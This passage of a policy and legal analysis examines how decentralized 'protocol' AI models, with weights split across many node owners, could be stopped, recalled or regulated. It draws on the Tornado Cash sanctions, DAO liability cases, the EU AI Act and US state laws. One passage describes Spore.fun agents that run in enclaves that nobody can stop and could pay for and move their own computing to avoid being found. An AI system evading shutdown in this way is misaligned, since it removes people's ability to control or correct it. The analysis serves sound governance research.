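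When a model has no operator, a government's power to stop it depends on how many of the nodes are in its country. Suppose two countries each have 40% of the nodes, spread at random over the stages. The chance that one country has all ten replicas of some stage is about 0.02%, so its government could almost never stop the model by ordering its own residents to disconnect. For the two countries together, with 80% of the nodes, the chance is 53%. Agreements between governments would therefore matter much more than any one government's powers.

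The incapacitation gap also differs here from Hu and Rong's description. An order to one owner achieves nothing, but an order that reaches all ten owners of one stage can end the service if nobody replaces them. The authorities' main difficulty would be finding all ten and having power over them, which is closer to an accountability problem.

### Tornado Cash

Hu and Rong's main evidence for the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so an observer can't match the deposit to the withdrawal. The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone uses them.

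The developers put the first contracts on Ethereum in 2019 and could initially change them. They gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to Willett (2024) in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court opinion. At least twenty contracts, including the pools, became permanently unchangeable. The developers then announced a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with digital tokens. The DAO could add projects and change optional features, but it could not change the pools.

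On 8 August 2022 the US government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash that prohibited Americans from dealing with the service. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), more than $7 billion had been laundered through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. OFAC (2022), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, replaced the original listing with a revised one that November.

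Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service. A district court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but the appeals court reversed on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block foreign nationals' property, and Judge Willett held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts are not property because nobody can own, control or change them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. According to Rathbone, in *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, the Treasury cited the "novel legal and policy issues" raised by such sanctions. In April 2025 the district court still entered a final judgment that the sanctions listing had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

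The criminal cases, by contrast, led to two convictions, though the pools kept running throughout. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. US prosecutors also charged a third developer, Roman Semenov.

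### What the sanctions did to its use

Hu and Rong write correctly that punishment and sanctions had "no causal purchase on the running code", but people used the service much less. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) measured the service's activity on Ethereum up to December 2023 and found that its average weekly transactions fell by 72% after the sanctions were announced. The service's main websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions that involved its addresses.

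*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a steeper fall, of more than 90% within a month on each of three blockchains. The lower figure is probably the better guide for Ethereum. The paper gives a pre-sanctions average there of more than 3,800 deposits a week, which would add up to over 500,000 between January 2020 and August 2022, but its own count for the whole period to June 2025 is only about 202,000. Brownworth and colleagues' averages, 1,184 a week before the sanctions and 307 after, fit that total well.

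The two teams also disagree about whether the service recovered. Brownworth and colleagues found that the amounts held in all but the largest Ethereum pool eventually rose above their earlier levels, so the service could still hide transactions. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months. The largest pool held most of the money, which may explain part of the difference. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) described the results after two years as mixed. Cristodaro and colleagues' abstract mentions a limited rebound after the government lifted the sanctions, but their detailed analysis finds none.

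The sanctions also affected companies that had no part in writing the service. On Ethereum, specialised firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks, and 12 of them produced about 79% of all blocks. Some large builders began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions after the district court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023. From then on, two builders produced over half of the blocks that still included these transactions. Those blocks earned lower fees than others, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the builders who kept including the transactions did so out of conviction.

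The case is therefore weak evidence for the accountability gap, because the authorities found the developers and many businesses that people used to reach the service. It is strong evidence for an incapacitation gap, since none of them could change the pools. But it counts against Hu and Rong's claim that such a gap is enough to defeat rules addressed to people, because the sanction persuaded most users to stay away from the program even though it could not stop it.

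### How far the comparison holds

Keeping a stored contract on Ethereum costs almost nothing. Every full copy of the ledger contains it, and the operators of the computers that keep the ledger earn their money from all the other transactions. A protocol model needs expensive processors for every word it generates, and the owners of those processors expect the model's customers to pay for them. A fall in demand should therefore damage a protocol model more than a stored contract.

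Sanctions might still not shut the network down. In the earlier example, 70 machines share $10 million a year, and their owners could each earn $120,000 elsewhere. If sanctions cut revenue by 72%, as they cut Tornado Cash transactions, the remaining $2.8 million would pay for about 23 machines at that rate. If the 47 machines that left were random, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one replica of every stage remained. The network would shrink to about a third of its size and probably keep running, but with too few replicas to cope well with further losses.

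The property ruling would also help a protocol network much less. A node owner can own and control a graphics card and the file stored on it, and can keep other people from using them. Willett's reasons for treating the pools as nobody's property don't seem to apply to the card or the file, although no court has considered the question for a model split into stages. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's commentary, similarly says that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, so the ruling would not seem to cover them.

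### The operator and the software's authors

If a model has an operator, the operator is the obvious party to hold responsible. A company with the powers that Pluralis had over Pluralis-8B could hardly argue that it had no control over the outcome. Giving up those powers could reduce its legal exposure but might not prevent prosecution. Prosecutors charged the Tornado Cash developers even though they had given up control of the pools two years before the sanctions.

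Authors who only publish code bear less responsibility. Someone who writes training software but never runs it doesn't choose the data or see the finished model, and can't withdraw a version that others have installed. The Tornado Cash developers did more than publish unchangeable code. They also created a registry of relayers, the middlemen who helped users withdraw money without leaving a trace, and the registry passed fees to holders of the service's TORN tokens. An author who maintains the software, earns from its use and learns of a specific danger seems much easier to hold responsible than one who left years ago.

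### Node owners

Each node owner supplies something the model needs, but it is hard to blame an individual owner for a particular answer. The owner of a middle stage receives only activations and may not know that a customer has asked about nerve agents. If ten interchangeable machines hold a stage, the model would also have given the same answer without any one of them.

That changes once someone tells the owners about the danger. An owner who has read a detailed warning and continues to accept payment knows what the machine is contributing to, even without seeing any prompts. Regulators could therefore publish a notice that names the model and asks owners to disconnect until the network has installed a correction. The builders' response to the 2023 ruling suggests that some owners would comply once their legal position was clear. Owners with large datacenters and a public name would probably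 disconnect first, because they have more to fear than people who contributed a home graphics card under an invented name.

### People with votes or a share of the revenue

US courts have already had to decide whether a DAO's members can be liable for what it does. Ooki DAO ran a trading service whose founders had handed control to token holders, partly hoping to escape regulation. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together without forming a company. The court allowed the agency to deliver the legal papers through the DAO's website chat box and online forum. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment, with a penalty of $643,542 and an order to shut down the website.

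That unusual approach made it possible to address the group without first identifying its members. But the default judgment is weak precedent because the DAO never presented a defence. In a separate $250,000 settlement, the agency had also held the two founders personally liable because they were token holders who had voted. Summer Mersinger, one of the agency's commissioners, objected that this would discourage people from taking part in good governance. Her objection is serious for protocol models, because cautious contributors won't vote on a safety correction if voting makes them liable.

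In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and several of its large investors. Lido earns fees by pooling cryptocurrency that people lend to help run Ethereum. In November 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the investor had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership, and that three investment firms could be partners because they helped run it. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth firm because the complaint did not show that it was involved. The ruling allowed the suit to go ahead but did not decide whether anyone was liable.

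California law defines a partnership as two or more people carrying on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they intend to form one. Long's proposal, in which contributors own a share of the model, vote on its development and divide the revenue, comes close to that description. Each partner is generally liable for all of the partnership's debts. A contributor with a 2% share of $10 million in annual revenue would earn $200,000, but might face a claim for an entire $50 million judgment if the other partners could not be found. Contributors who received a fixed fee for computing and had no vote would look more like suppliers than partners.

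A network could limit this risk by forming a company or another recognised legal body, which would also give regulators someone to address. Hu and Rong discuss a related proposal, the "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that humans would own and AI systems would operate. They object that fining the owners would not stop a system that the owners can't control. This objection would be much weaker for a protocol network if the company held every replica of one stage, because the company could then obey an order to stop.

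### Companies that sell access

Resellers are the easiest to find, since they advertise and take payments. Each can filter or block only its own traffic, so an order to one has a limited effect. Orders to all of them could reduce use of the network, as the loss of websites and exchanges did for Tornado Cash. Determined users could still buy access directly from a first-stage holder, but most businesses would not, and the network depends on their money.

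### What European law requires

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. An operator that trained a model on contributors' machines and sold access under its own brand would fit this definition, but a contributor who only supplied computing power probably would not.

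Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. This works well for a run with an operator. The hypothetical run has no coordinator, so the Commission would have to treat 70 people with invented names as one body. Hu and Rong point out that the Act does not say how to deal with pseudonymous developers.

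Under the guidelines, if the developers clearly exclude the EU market, a company that builds the model into its own product and sells it there counts as the model's provider and could inherit all the duties. A company that trains an existing model further becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original model's training computation, so safety fine-tuning on the scale discussed earlier would not make anyone a provider.

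Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, as getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Disabling a protocol model's service might therefore satisfy that definition even if every holder kept a copy of its stage.

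The Commission addresses Article 93 requests to providers, so it could not use them against a node owner who is not a provider. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk, and could use those powers against a reseller's chatbot.

Legal duties also depend on how much computation was used to train the model. The guidelines use 10²³ training operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents. Pluralis-8B, at 3.1 × 10²², is below both thresholds. Covenant-72B is above the first but used only about a twentieth of the computation at the second.

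### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its duties fall on "frontier developers", people who have trained such a model or initiated its training. "Initiated" fits an operator well, because the operator starts the run even if contributors do most of the computing. It is less clear whether a contributor who supplied one node in 70 has "trained" the model.

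A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a network that earned $10 million would have to report but would not face these penalties for failing to do so. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a contributor or reseller could do so without waiting for a vote.

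New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 with agreed amendments, sets a shorter reporting deadline. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized run described earlier, used about a two-hundredth of the computation needed to fall under California's law, so these deadlines don't yet apply to such models. A future network without an operator would have trouble meeting them. Because nobody would have all the records, each company or first-stage holder could truthfully say it had not yet seen enough to determine that an incident had occurred. Contributors could avoid this by appointing one reporting officer before the run starts and requiring everyone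 to send their evidence to that officer.

### Rules built into the protocol

As a remedy, Hu and Rong propose relying less on telling people what to do and more on limiting what the system allows. They argue that a network's protocol (the technical rules its computers follow) can make a forbidden action fail, rather than leaving someone to be punished afterwards. The protocol would work like a barrier in the middle of a road, which stops cars whether or not their drivers know the traffic laws.

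Hu and Rong give two examples, both draft standards for AI agents on Ethereum. ERC-8004 creates registries for agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. An agent that doesn't register can't build a reputation or be found through the registry. ERC-8183 holds payment for a job until an evaluator confirms the result. Neither standard is widely used, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that an agent can avoid such rules by moving to a network that doesn't have them.

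A protocol model could use a similar method, although the following version is an inference and nobody appears to have built it. Nodes would process requests only while the model had a valid safety certificate, which would expire every week unless three of five independent bodies signed a new one. If an audit found the nerve-agent fault, the bodies would not sign, and the model would stop when its certificate expired, without anyone having to find the owners or agree on which country had jurisdiction.

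Owners could get around an expired certificate because they control their own machines. On Ethereum, other computers reject a transaction that breaks the rules, but dissenters in a protocol network could edit their software to ignore the expiry and, as with a vote to pause, carry on if together they held every stage. The certifying bodies could make this much harder by holding one whole stage themselves, like the safety body described earlier.

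Hu and Rong set four conditions for such rules to be acceptable. Legitimacy requires some democratic basis for the rules' power. Contestability means people can challenge and revise the rules, for example by having them expire unless renewed. Transparency requires an explanation people can understand as well as open code. Non-domination means no designer, rich token holder or large node owner can use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others. By these standards, a vote weighted by computing power would be a poor way to choose the five certifying bodies, because the people a nerve agent could harm would have no say.

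Another objection, which Hu and Rong largely accept, is that someone still has to write and amend the rules. They reply that this power has moved to hardware makers, core programmers and standards bodies, who are fewer and easier to address than anonymous users. That is a reasonable answer to the accountability gap, but the remedy still depends on rules addressed to someone. Hu and Rong also warn that these groups are often less accountable to the public than regulators are.

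Tornado Cash illustrates the difficulty with amendments. Nobody can change its pools, which protects them from interference but also meant that nobody could add a safeguard against laundering. The DAO's other rules could be amended by vote, and Brownworth and colleagues describe how an attacker gained full control of the voting in May 2023 before choosing to give it up. The attacker could have removed a protocol model's safety rules if they had been open to the same kind of vote.

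Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation requires DAOs to use contracts they can upgrade, but that keeping this ability may expose them to the sanctions that Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools escaped. For a protocol model, that exposure would be useful because a court can order the people who are able to amend the safety rules to do so. If the network published their names and limited what they could change without outside review, it would be easier to hold them responsible and harder for them to change the rules unchecked.

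## Is this a third category beside open-weight and closed models?

Lawmakers and researchers usually divide AI models into open-weight and closed models. A model is open-weight if anyone can download a complete, working set of its weights. It is closed if its developer keeps the complete set, or shares it only with parties it chooses, and everyone else can at most send the model requests. An unextractable protocol model fits neither definition, because the public can't download the complete set and no developer has it.

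That alone does not justify a third category. A category is useful for governance if the same rules work for all the models in it and at least some of those rules fail for other models. The distinction between open-weight and closed models passes this test. An order to delete the weights can eliminate a closed model that has not leaked, but it achieves almost nothing once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight one.

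*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives three consequences of releasing weights. People can adapt the model in ways its developer never intended, the developer can no longer withdraw it or see how people use it, and anyone can run it on their own machines. Only the second applies to an unextractable protocol model, and only in part. No single party can withdraw such a model, but the holders of one stage can if they act together.

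### Long's argument for a third paradigm

Long presents protocol models as a third paradigm beside closed models and open weights. Long's argument starts from the premise that frontier models are so expensive to train that only a handful of companies and governments will be able to make them. This seems right so far, since even Covenant-72B used far less computation than frontier models do.

Long then argues that open-weight models can't remain a counterweight, because no company will keep giving away something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Hu and Rong, though, companies that can't match the leaders' budgets release weights to attract developers, and some company will usually be in that position. Long accepts that releasing weights makes sense for a company that is behind. So open-weight models would probably keep being released, but stay some way behind the best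 closed ones.

Long next argues, by comparing electricity use, that a network that pays its contributors could gather more computing power than any company. Meta planned to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2024, which would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much. Volunteers fall far short of either. Folding@home, which runs biology simulations on volunteers' computers, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second), against about 350 for Meta's processors.

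This is the weakest step. Bitcoin shows that payment attracts machines and electricity, but miners work separately, while machines training a model must exchange data throughout. Long also compares all the world's miners with one company's purchases. Kryś and colleagues point out that the largest cloud companies can adopt any technique that improves decentralized training, so better techniques would not necessarily help decentralized networks catch up.

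Long's fourth premise is that contributors will invest only if they can earn from the model's use, which requires that nobody can copy it. Long and colleagues use the economists' term "excludability" for the ability to deny a product to people who haven't paid. They measure it by dividing the computation needed to obtain an equivalent model by the computation needed to train one from scratch. An open-weight model would score about 0, because downloading it takes almost no computation. A closed model would score close to 1 if nobody could steal or imitate it. Their protocol model scored about 0.6 when they tested it by stitching mismatched layers together, so by this measure it is closer to a closed model than to an open one.

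A simpler way to pay contributors would be for a company to rent their machines at a fixed rate and keep the model, as companies already do with cloud servers. But the company would need the money in advance, and Long wants people with a good idea and no capital to be able to start a run.

Long concludes that protocol models are a separate paradigm with two defining properties: many parties can train the model without trusting one another, and the full weights can never leave the protocol. The argument gives some support to a third way of making and financing models. But these properties concern only who makes a model and who can copy it, and a regulator also needs to know who can stop it and who can carry out an order.

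### Distributed, decentralized and split models

Several existing classifications of models are finer than open versus closed. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates computers at distant sites, from decentralized training, in which a community supplies the computers and nobody coordinates them centrally. They classify training runs by the number of parties and places involved. xAI trained Grok 3 as one party in one place, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several datacenters, and INTELLECT-1 had many contributors in many places. They had no example of several parties training a model in one place.

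The distinction is useful because a distributed run has an organisation that can receive an order, however far apart its machines are. Pluralis-8B was partly both, because outsiders supplied some of the machines but Pluralis coordinated the run. The distinction does not show who has the weights. INTELLECT-1 gave each participant a full copy, but a protocol model with as many parties in as many places would not give anyone a full copy.

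Research on how developers release models comes closer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, cloud or API access (which lets other software send requests), downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and stresses that risks and benefits depend on which components a developer publishes. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) includes a method for tracking openness component by component.

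A protocol model and Meta's Llama are open in nearly opposite ways. Long complains in *A Third Path* that people can download Llama's weights but can't see its training data or change its training code. A protocol model can have public data and code but not public weights. On a single scale from closed to open, both might fall somewhere in the middle, even though an auditor could do very different things with them.

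These scales also assume that someone chooses the level of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Solaiman's levels and two related proposals all describe decisions "a developer makes about its own interface". In a protocol network without an operator, no developer can make that choice alone. Even to publish the weights, the contributors would first have to assemble them.

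### Four kinds of model compared

The table draws on the earlier sections. Its last column is inferred from the published design, on the assumption that no operator holds every stage.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Decentralized run with a full copy for everyone | Unextractable protocol model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can copy it | The company | Anyone | Every participant | One holder of each stage, acting together |
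| Who can inspect its internals | The company and evaluators it admits | Anyone | Every participant | Each holder for its own stage; the whole model only with help from every stage |
| Who can modify it | The company | Anyone, on their own copy | Every participant, on their own copy | The holders together, though one holder can tamper with its own stage |
| Who can stop it | The company | Everyone who runs a copy, together | All participants together, if nobody has published it | All the holders of any one stage |
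| Who can recall it | The company, if nothing has leaked | Practically nobody | All participants together, if nobody has published it | All the holders, if nobody has extracted it |
| Who can be ordered to act | The company | The developer before release; afterwards, each user for their own copy | The organiser, and each participant for its own copy | Companies that sell access, and the holders of a stage if the authorities can find them |

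A training run in which every participant has a copy of the model doesn't need its own category. The model becomes open-weight as soon as one participant publishes it. Until then, it resembles a closed model that could leak from any participant.

### Three ways to classify an unextractable model

The best argument for a new category is that some rules make sense only for these models. A government could require an independent body to hold one whole stage, require a confidential register of who holds which stage, or ban keeping all the checkpoints together. Such rules would add little for an ordinary closed model, which its company can already shut off, and would come too late for an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

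Another view is that a protocol model is just a closed model with many owners. Customers send requests and pay for answers in the same way, and a regulator would want the same tests, filters and incident reports. Several companies can already own a joint venture, and the law can treat the venture as a single entity. The comparison works well if the contributors have set up a body that can make decisions and carry them out. Without one, it explains who receives the revenue better than who controls the model. A company's board can order its staff to switch off the servers, but if contributors vote to shut a model down, anyone who ignores the vote can keep their machine running.

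Hu and Rong's framework suggests placing each system on several independent scales instead of in a category. They describe six layers: the weights, the training, the computing, the harness (software that gives a model its instructions and tools), the identity of whoever is behind the system, and its ownership, which includes who can override it. A system can be centralized on some layers and decentralized on others. For example, many people could train and own a protocol model that customers reach through one company's harness.

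The six scales describe mixed cases well, but the one for weights doesn't fit a protocol model. It runs from proprietary models through paid access and open weights to altered copies that nobody tracks, so moving along it mostly means that more people have complete copies. A protocol model's weights are split among many owners, and the design is meant to keep anyone from having a complete copy. The scales also do little to help a legislator decide which rule applies.

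### Hard cases

Models can be compared by the fewest parties who can run them together and the fewest who can stop them. A group can stop a model if the parties outside it don't have enough of the weights between them to run it. In a protocol network with seven stages, ten replicas of each and a different owner for every node, running the model takes at least seven owners, one per stage, and stopping it takes at least ten, all the owners of a single stage. This measure is derived here from the definitions of stages and replicas, and is not used by Long or by Hu and Rong. It counts only who has the weights, not who could cut off access in other ways.

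| Case | Fewest parties who can run it | Fewest who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company splits its own model across several sites | 1 | 1 |
| 70 participants each have a full copy | 1 | 70 |
| 70 owners hold seven stages with ten replicas each | 7 | 10 |
| The same 70 owners, plus an operator that keeps a full set of checkpoints | 1 | 11 |
| Three governments each hold every replica of one of three stages | 3 | 1 |
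| The same 70 owners, any 36 of whom can vote to reconstruct the model | 7 | 35 |
| An anonymous owner's machine holds the only copy, sealed in an enclave | 1 | 1 |

Splitting a model's weights is not enough to put it in a new category. If a company splits its own model, the model may work exactly like a protocol model, but one organisation can still copy it, stop it and obey an order. Kryś and colleagues would call the model's training distributed.

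An operator with a full set of checkpoints can run the model alone, but if contributors hold all the stages, they can also continue without the operator. Stopping the model then means stopping both the operator and the ten owners of one stage. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a related system in which each worker trains only one block of the model. In one test, six workers trained three blocks while a coordinator averaged their updates and assembled the complete model. Like Pluralis-8B, that model was closed by the definition above, even though no worker needed a full copy.

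The three governments, by contrast, all have to cooperate to use the model, so any of them can stop it. They are easy to identify, so a treaty could treat them as joint owners. They should keep their machines in different countries, because a government that hosted all three stages could seize the whole model. Morphing would add little because the holders never change, though it would still protect against a thief who took the three parts at different times.

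Letting the owners reconstruct the model by vote gives them a lawful way to do what seven cooperating owners could already do in secret. It also makes the model harder to end. If every owner keeps an encrypted snapshot and a share of the key, the model can survive the withdrawal of all ten holders of one stage, because any 36 remaining owners could restore it. Ending it would require at least 35 owners to withdraw, including all ten holders of some stage. If the owners reconstructed the model and gave it to one company, it would become an ordinary closed model.

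Counting the parties who can stop a model works poorly for the sealed model. One person can stop it by unplugging the machine, just as one company can stop a closed model, but the authorities may never find that person. Hu and Rong's real example is Spore.fun, whose agents run in enclaves on machines from an open computing market. Even the people who deployed the agents can't inspect or stop them. An agent that pays for its own computing could also move before anyone found the machine. Unextractability can't define the category either, because nobody can read the weights inside such an enclave, yet rules about stages would be useless there.

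A third category seems justified, but it should cover only models that no single party can run. That includes the 70-owner network, with or without a vote, and the three governments' model. It excludes the company's split model, the run with a full set of checkpoints and the sealed machine. An order to stop or recall a model in this category has to reach a group, and someone has to work out in advance which group is enough. For testing, filters and incident reports, the rules for closed models would mostly work if the network appointed someone to carry them out. No run with published details belongs in this category yet.

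### The European open-source exemption

EU law has no such category. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from some of its duties, but only if their weights are public. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the licence must let people freely access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, in a form that makes this possible. Publishing training data and code instead of the weights does not qualify a model for the exemption.

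Charging for access is a separate obstacle. The European Commission says that a model doesn't qualify if its provider hosts it exclusively on a paid platform. Long wants protocol models to earn money in a similar way. Making access free would not be enough for them to qualify, because the weights would still be hidden.

The provider of a protocol model would therefore have to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It would also have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as even exempt open-source providers must. Public code and data should make much of the documentation easy to write, but a network without an operator might have nobody to write up the test results or appoint the representative. The exemption also ends once a model poses systemic risk. The European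 Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source providers then face the additional safety and security duties.

Outsiders can't run their own tests on a protocol model's weights, so they depend more on the network's documentation of its tests, which is a good reason to keep the documentation duty. One could still argue for extending the exemption, since it is partly meant to reward transparency and a protocol model could publish the training data that an exempt model may keep secret.

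### How US rules drew the line

NTIA counts weights as widely available if the developer has released them openly to the public, by download or "through other mechanisms". A protocol network may let strangers download one stage of the model when they join, but a single stage is not usable on its own. An unextractable model would therefore not count as having widely available weights. NTIA concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to decide whether the government should restrict open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks.

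The US export-control agency, BIS (2025), made a similar distinction in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule initially covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. Open-weight models were exempt because US export regulations do not apply to published software and technology, according to the National Law Review.

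A protocol model above these limits would have counted as closed, because nobody had published its weights. It would then have been unclear whether sending one stage abroad counted as exporting the model. If it did, the network might have needed permission to send stages to many of its foreign contributors. One exception covered companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, but they had to store the weights under security standards that a home computer would be unlikely to meet. If sending a single stage did not count, a developer could have avoided the rule by exporting the model in seven parts.

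The Commerce Department dropped the rule before anyone had to resolve this question. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge told staff not to enforce it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department promised a replacement but gave no date. Any new control on weights should specify how it applies to part of a model.

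### Would spreading power lower the overall risk?

Long claims that protocol models would reduce the risks of frontier AI overall, mainly because no company or government would control them. For example, Long argues that if most students learned from a few companies' AI tutors, those companies would influence what students thought about questions such as whether oligopolies are bad, without revealing how they had trained the models. Long also expects companies to race less, because cooperation would produce better models than rivalry. Finally, Long objects that the countries where AI companies are based can set rules for users elsewhere who had no say in them.

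The newsletter Import AI makes the more modest prediction that successful decentralized training could add "loose federations of organizations pooling compute" to the companies already competing. This seems more likely than an end to the race, because a network would be one more competitor unless it clearly outperformed every company, and that outcome depends on the weakest step in Long's argument.

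Ownership could also become concentrated again, because the owners of large clusters can join a protocol network too, as Long notes. In *A Third Path*, Long hopes market forces will lead to one giant model. That might make the tutor problem worse, since even more students could learn from the same model, although they could at least inspect its training data.

The more convincing benefit is that no executive, official or thief could take the model and use it alone, as one party could with a closed model. This is a large gain for anyone who fears that a company or government might use very capable AI to seize power. Laws that hold a single controller responsible would not help much if that controller were the government itself, or were powerful enough to ignore the government.

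But a single controller can also withdraw a dangerous model within hours and answer for it in court. If the danger comes from the model or its users, needing ten owners to act instead of one is a serious disadvantage. Long does not estimate how these risks compare. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall, and recommend judging how much risk it adds beyond what other models already pose. For the protocol models trained so far, the added risk is probably small, because people can already download stronger open-weight models.

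For a frontier-scale model, Long's claim is hard to accept as it stands, because Long offers no solution to the No-Off Problem. But the three governments' model shows that a design can spread the power to use a model without making the model hard to stop. The independent safety body suggested earlier, which would hold one whole stage, could make this possible for a protocol network too. The body could still abuse its veto, for instance by demanding money from the contributors, but that seems a smaller danger than either a company that can use a very capable model as it likes or a network that nobody can stop in time.
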